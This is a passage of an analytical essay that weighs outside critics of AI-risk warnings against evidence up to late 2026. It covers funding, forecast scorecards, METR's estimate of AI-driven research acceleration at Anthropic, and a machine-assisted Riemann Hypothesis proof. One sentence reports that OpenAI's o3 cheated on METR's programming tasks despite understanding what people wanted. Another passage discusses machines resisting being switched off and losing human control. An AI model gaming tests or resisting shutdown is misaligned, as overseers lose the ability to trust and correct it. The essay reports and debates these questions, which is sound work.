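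Transformer's account has the most detail on money. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups concerned with powerful AI. The same few donors fund many of the training programmes, and the people involved often work, live and socialise together. Many publish on their own forums instead of in journals. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked some of them why, one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Matthews works at Coefficient Giving, so critics can discount his change of mind.

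Companies may gain from the alarm as well. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, and Transformer describes executives who warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the people who can prevent it. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the scholars Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

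These criticisms identify a real weakness. Friends who share funders and read one another's drafts do not form their opinions independently, so the number of people in AI safety is poor evidence that they are right. The size of the grants is also poor evidence, because many of the donors are longtermists, who think effects on the far future should dominate decisions, as AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains. Someone with that view would pay for research on extinction even if extinction were very unlikely.

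Money explains the shift as a whole less well, though. If it were the main cause, opinion should have moved mostly among people who received grants, and roughly in step with spending. Musk's $10 million came in 2015, yet five years later ARCHES still identified no technical agenda that treated extinction at length. The largest changes in opinion coincided with advances in computer vision and the release of ChatGPT. Hinton didn't need a grant and gave up a job at Google to speak out. But publicity peaked at the same moments as the technical surprises, so the timing can't fully separate the two explanations.

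One reader of Matthews's essay doubted that the movement had made AI any safer, since companies would have studied reliability anyway and films had already made rogue machines familiar. Another suggested that early safety enthusiasts might have started the race they feared by introducing DeepMind's founders to backers and helping OpenAI get started. Both objections could be true even if the warnings were right, because they concern whether the outsiders did good, which depends on how AI would have developed without them.

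## Outside critics of AI risk claims

Many of those who consider warnings about AI risk mistaken or exaggerated are outsiders too. Emily Bender is a linguist, Alex Hanna a sociologist, Steven Pinker a psychologist and David Deutsch a physicist. Maciej Cegłowski is a programmer who runs a bookmarking website. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, though he also founded an AI company and sold it to Uber. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, worked in AI research before taking up economics. Some insiders agree with them on important points, including Yann LeCun and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

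The critics make four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Current methods will stall well short of human-level intelligence | Marcus, Deutsch, LeCun |
| Very capable AI would not threaten human survival | Pinker, Cegłowski, LeCun |
| Change will be slow enough to manage | Narayanan and Kapoor, Hanson |
| Talk of extinction serves the AI companies | Bender and Hanna, Marcus |

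Someone can accept one claim about AI risk and reject another. Marcus doubts that current AI is very capable, but he still thinks it is dangerous. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus believes AI will cause deaths and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

### Will current methods stall?

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on cases unlike the ones they learned from. He says that language models imitate text without reliably reasoning about it, so they will keep making things up. AI companies expect larger models and more data to solve this, because performance has improved steadily with size. Marcus replies in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that this pattern is only an empirical observation that can fade, like the trend towards denser computer chips. In a 2012 essay,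 Deutsch made the deeper objection that nobody could program general intelligence before philosophers had explained how people create new knowledge.

The methods have kept improving for longer than Marcus expected, though no law guarantees further progress. His worst mistake was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in the field, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

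On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and found every step valid. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) made fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and her co-authors coined in 2021 for systems that, in their view, stitch words together without regard to meaning.

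Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed general intelligence. He gave two main reasons. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude had relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which has no equivalent in medicine or business. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, which didn't lead to much else.

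Marcus's point about guidance is only partly right. In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the direction but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Marcus's point about checking is better, and he says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields. But if AI can make rapid progress wherever a computer can check the answer, current methods have not stalled in general, and the question becomes how many important tasks have answers that a computer can check.

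Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion, calling the Riemann Hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In *Superintelligence*, for example, Nick Bostrom imagines a machine that turns the solar system into computing equipment in order to prove the hypothesis. But his example illustrates the danger of a badly chosen goal and doesn't predict how dangerous a system would be by the time it found a proof.

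### Scoring the forecasts

Marcus deserves credit for publishing predictions with dates. At the start of 2025 he listed 25 of them, sorted by confidence, in *Review of past predictions*. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he judged that 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions had been correct.

That score is less impressive because many of the predictions were safe, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce. Most enthusiasts would have agreed, so these successes can't show which side understands AI better. Two other predictions are more informative. He said AI would not reach human level in 2025, whereas Elon Musk had guessed that it would probably be smarter than any one person by about the end of that year. He also said no single system would manage more than four of ten difficult tasks, such as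 writing accurate short biographies or understanding a new film. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scored forecasts from many people, judged his prediction about the tasks correct.

The ten tasks come from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if AI's chance of succeeding is above 91 per cent (20,000 ÷ 22,000). If Marcus wins, Brundage was probably overconfident, but even someone who gave AI an 80 per cent chance would have taken Marcus's side.

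Marcus also admits some errors, including his doubt that OpenAI would raise another large sum. He writes that he was "flat out wrong" about investors. He then suggested, with medium confidence, that AI companies' valuations might start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled between October 2024 and October 2025.

Most other forecasters also expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert surveyed was "substantially underestimating" progress. Benjamin Todd compared other forecasts, including his own, with results and found that superforecasters had been among the furthest off. Heads of AI companies were too optimistic, but what they promised in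 six months usually arrived in six to 18. A few forecasts also expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14 per cent in 2026, 33 per cent by the end of 2030 | 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed |
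| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026, if OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, not yet formally validated in October, holds up |
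| Score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 | Some forecasters: about 90 per cent | About 80 per cent |
| An OpenAI "o-series" model solves a million-dollar mathematics problem in 2025 | Aidan McLau: 60 per cent | It did not |

Todd founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, so a critic might suspect him of choosing comparisons that suit him. But he includes his own misses, and the institute reached the same conclusion about its experts. The misses aren't independent, because progress sped up in 2024 and anyone who expected it to slow down again was bound to underestimate several measures at once. Most of the forecasters in the table are not known for dismissing AI risk, so critics were not the only people who made this mistake.

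### Unreliable on long tasks

The critics' best evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published figures on how often their models complete real work that employees give them. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Google's models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's only on tasks that would take about 16 minutes. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible instructions. Projections based on benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

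If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each 16 minutes of work without a failure, its chance of getting through an eight-hour day, which contains 30 such periods, is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Real failures are less regular, and people can check the work and ask the model to try again. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a more direct measure. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

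A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work doubled every four months, it would reach the projected level only 20 months late, which would do little to ease worries about the next decade. Naam's claim that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026 is therefore more important, because the gap will keep widening if that continues. However, four months is a short period, and employees may give a model harder tasks as they learn to trust it.

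### Is AI speeding up AI research?

People who fear a rapid loss of control expect AI to speed up its own development. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Critics could fairly point out in September that no developer had reported a sustained doubling.

That has since become harder to argue. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After eleven weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence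 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

There are several reasons for caution:

- METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and said that its index might exaggerate progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check.
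- The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the models of all developers are included, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports.
- Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending explains much of the acceleration.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the deletions by saying that publishing the details could help other companies go faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement. The wording of the August statement also gives some grounds for distrust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that a private version of the same report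 put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed two.

A doubling at one company is evidence against the view that AI can't yet contribute much to AI research. It is much weaker evidence for runaway self-improvement, because people still direct the work and the speed-up could level off.

### Would capable systems be dangerous?

Pinker accepts that machines may become very intelligent but thinks people who fear them confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that a machine's goals don't follow from its intelligence. He also finds it absurd to think that a system clever enough to remake the world would ruin it by misunderstanding an instruction.

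Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't determine goals, but they disagree over whether a machine needs a hostile goal to do harm. Bostrom and Steve Omohundro argued that it doesn't, because money, computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. Pinker's argument that an intelligent machine wouldn't misunderstand its instructions was a good reply to stories about machines that take instructions too literally. But it doesn't cover a system that understands what people want and does something else, as OpenAI's o3 did when it cheated on METR's programming tasks.

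Cegłowski doubts that intelligence brings that much power. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), he recalls that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat emus in the 1930s, although people are far cleverer than emus. The example is a useful warning against assuming that intelligence can achieve anything. But people have wiped out many other species, often unintentionally, by destroying their habitats.

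The talk opens with the Los Alamos physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They could calculate the answer because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligent AI, which should make people less confident in predictions of either catastrophe or safety.

Marcus focuses on the word "extinction". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky usually answers that a beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without predicting the champion's moves. That is reasonable for chess, where both players start with equal forces, but a machine that depends on people for electricity and repairs would be at a disadvantage, at least at first.

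In his headline about what a former Anthropic employee had told the broadcaster, Marcus denies only that extinction will happen by 2030. Many people who are worried about AI would accept that. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If it were exactly 10 per cent and spread evenly over the ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4 per cent. Survival until then would therefore be nearly as likely on Hubinger's view as on Marcus's, and would do little to show which of them was right.

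### How quickly change spreads

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, gives an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change their habits, and rules often slow it further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to take decades, which would give people time to respond.

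So far the economy has behaved as the critics expected. Todd, who disagrees with them about much else, says AI has had no large effect on total output or employment. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, describes an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a menu on a property website.

But AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for law firms to adopt it, and the most feared scenarios begin inside those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer relies partly on an argument other than slow diffusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and expect people and organisations to stay in control. Slow diffusion gives little support to their expectation of continued control.

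In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that AI has not manipulated elections in the way many people predicted, while few observers foresaw the harm to some users from chatbots that flatter them. These examples support their view that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. That unpredictability should also make them less sure that the effects will be manageable.

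Hanson expected AI to improve gradually, with many organisations contributing, while Yudkowsky thought one project could make a sudden leap. Events up to 2026 have been closer to what Hanson expected. METR's findings at Anthropic could be an early sign that this pattern is changing, or they may only reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals, as Naam suggests.

### Who gains from the alarm

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that people who promise that AI will save the world and people who fear that AI will end it are exaggerating in the same way. They say both groups make the products sound immensely powerful and distract from harm that is already happening, such as the loss of paid work. Marcus similarly argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up, because their warnings attracted investors and persuaded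 governments that they needed the technology.

This claim can mean that the companies don't believe their own warnings, that the warnings make them richer, or that the warnings are false. Marcus himself rejects the first meaning. After Hubinger and others described their fears in public, he wrote that there was good reason to think some of the companies sincerely believed them. He may be right that the warnings helped to raise money, but the companies' revenue was also growing very fast, and nobody has separated the two effects. Even if the companies were insincere or profited from the warnings, the warnings could still be true.

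If the warnings were only advertising, we would expect the companies to avoid anything that costs them money. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed. A slowdown could cost the laboratories a lot of money, but calling for one requires little of them, and a company near the front may gain if its competitors slow down too. Delaying their own work would therefore be better evidence of the companies' sincerity than publishing essays.

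### Wrong about capability, right about danger?

Marcus's mistake about mathematics does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from very capable AI is

chance that AI becomes very capable × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose a critic once put the first chance at 20 per cent and the second at 5 per cent, for a combined chance of 1 per cent, while an advocate of the warnings put them at 20 and 50 per cent, for a combined chance of 10 per cent. After the results of 2025 and 2026, both raise the first chance to 80 per cent, which brings the critic's combined estimate to 4 per cent and the advocate's to 40 per cent. Both should be more worried than before, but the advocate's estimate is still ten times the critic's because benchmark scores don't measure the second chance.

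In 2022 LeCun said in an interview that no language model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer such questions. He also argues that engineers can build AI to obey fixed limits, and the failed prediction does not affect that argument. Critics whose only reason for calm was that AI would stall are in a weaker position, because they now need another reason.

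### The eight markers applied to the critics

The scores below use the same rules as those for Yudkowsky and his institute. Marcus represents the outsiders because he has the longest record, and Narayanan and Kapoor are there for comparison.

| Marker | Marcus, 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the evidence | 1 | 1 | All three follow the research closely |
| Proposes a test | 1 | ½ | Marcus has a dated bet with judges; the other two expect change over decades |
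| Corrects errors | ½ | 1 | Marcus admits errors about investors but not about mathematics; Kapoor announced in 2025 that a model had solved a test he helped to design |
| Has some specialists' support | 1 | 1 | LeCun and others share some of their views |
| Gains evidence | ½ | ½ | Real work supports them; mathematics and METR's report do not |
| Explains the experts' mistake | 1 | 1 | They say that tests favour easily checked tasks, and that people confuse inventing a tool with adopting it |
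| Limits the claim | ½ | 1 | Marcus gives dates but exaggerates; the others describe a likely outcome |
| Fits the measurements | ½ | 1 | Marcus's talk of diminishing returns fits poorly with recent results |
| Total | 6 | 7 | |

Yudkowsky scored 5 for 2026, one point less than Marcus. Scoring two half-points differently would remove that lead, and these scores are no more objective than the earlier ones. The result also depends on which of Marcus's claims is scored. If only his 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall is counted, he gets no points for gaining evidence or fitting the measurements, and his total also falls to 5.

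Narayanan and Kapoor score highest partly because their claims are the most modest. Predicting that a new technology will spread much as earlier ones did involves few statements that could turn out embarrassingly wrong. That prediction is usually sensible, but it would seem just as natural shortly before a technology broke the pattern.

Cegłowski suggested judging the advocates by their outward traits. When strangers in robes come to the door with a clever argument about a spaceship, he argued, most people look at the robes instead of refuting the argument. He thought the wealth, grandiosity and science-fiction tastes of many people who worried about AI were a reason to distrust them. A layperson who can't follow the technical debate has some excuse for judging this way. But such traits were poor guides to who was right in the historical cases, and by 2026 the people worried about AI also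 include the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

### Who is the establishment now?

In 2009 leading AI researchers were clearly the establishment. A panel of them doubted that AI would escape control, and Yudkowsky, who warned that it might, had no position in the field. By late 2026 people who run AI laboratories were giving such warnings too. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Critics of the warnings can therefore describe themselves as dissenters from an industry worth trillions of dollars.

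Advocates of a slowdown can argue that they have little control over government or the laboratories. President Trump opposed a slowdown, while Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's fears and Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The laboratories are also still building the systems that their leaders warn about.

Specialists outside the laboratories are less alarmed about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gave 2050 as its experts' median date for AI that outperforms top professionals in nearly all non-physical work, assuming that it arrives this century. The institute's finding that progress has been underestimated is a reason to think that date is too late. Still, the forecast shows that there is no consensus on whether laboratory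 heads are right.

Both sides can claim to have been persecuted. In *Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren*, an interview in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stephan reports that OpenAI had its own emoji of a grumpy Marcus and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called him a troll. Marcus recalls that a New York Times review likened Yudkowsky and Soares's book to Scientology. Altman would probably have been rude about a persistent critic whether or not the critic was right, and a reviewer can find a book cultish without checking its argument, so neither insult is much evidence of whether its target is right.

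A judgement by people who had examined the evidence and had no stake in the answer would deserve more weight. METR comes closer to this standard than the laboratories or most of their critics, though it is known for its concern about AI risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. People are more believable when they report something they didn't expect than when they repeat what they have said for years, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence that changed the team's minds.
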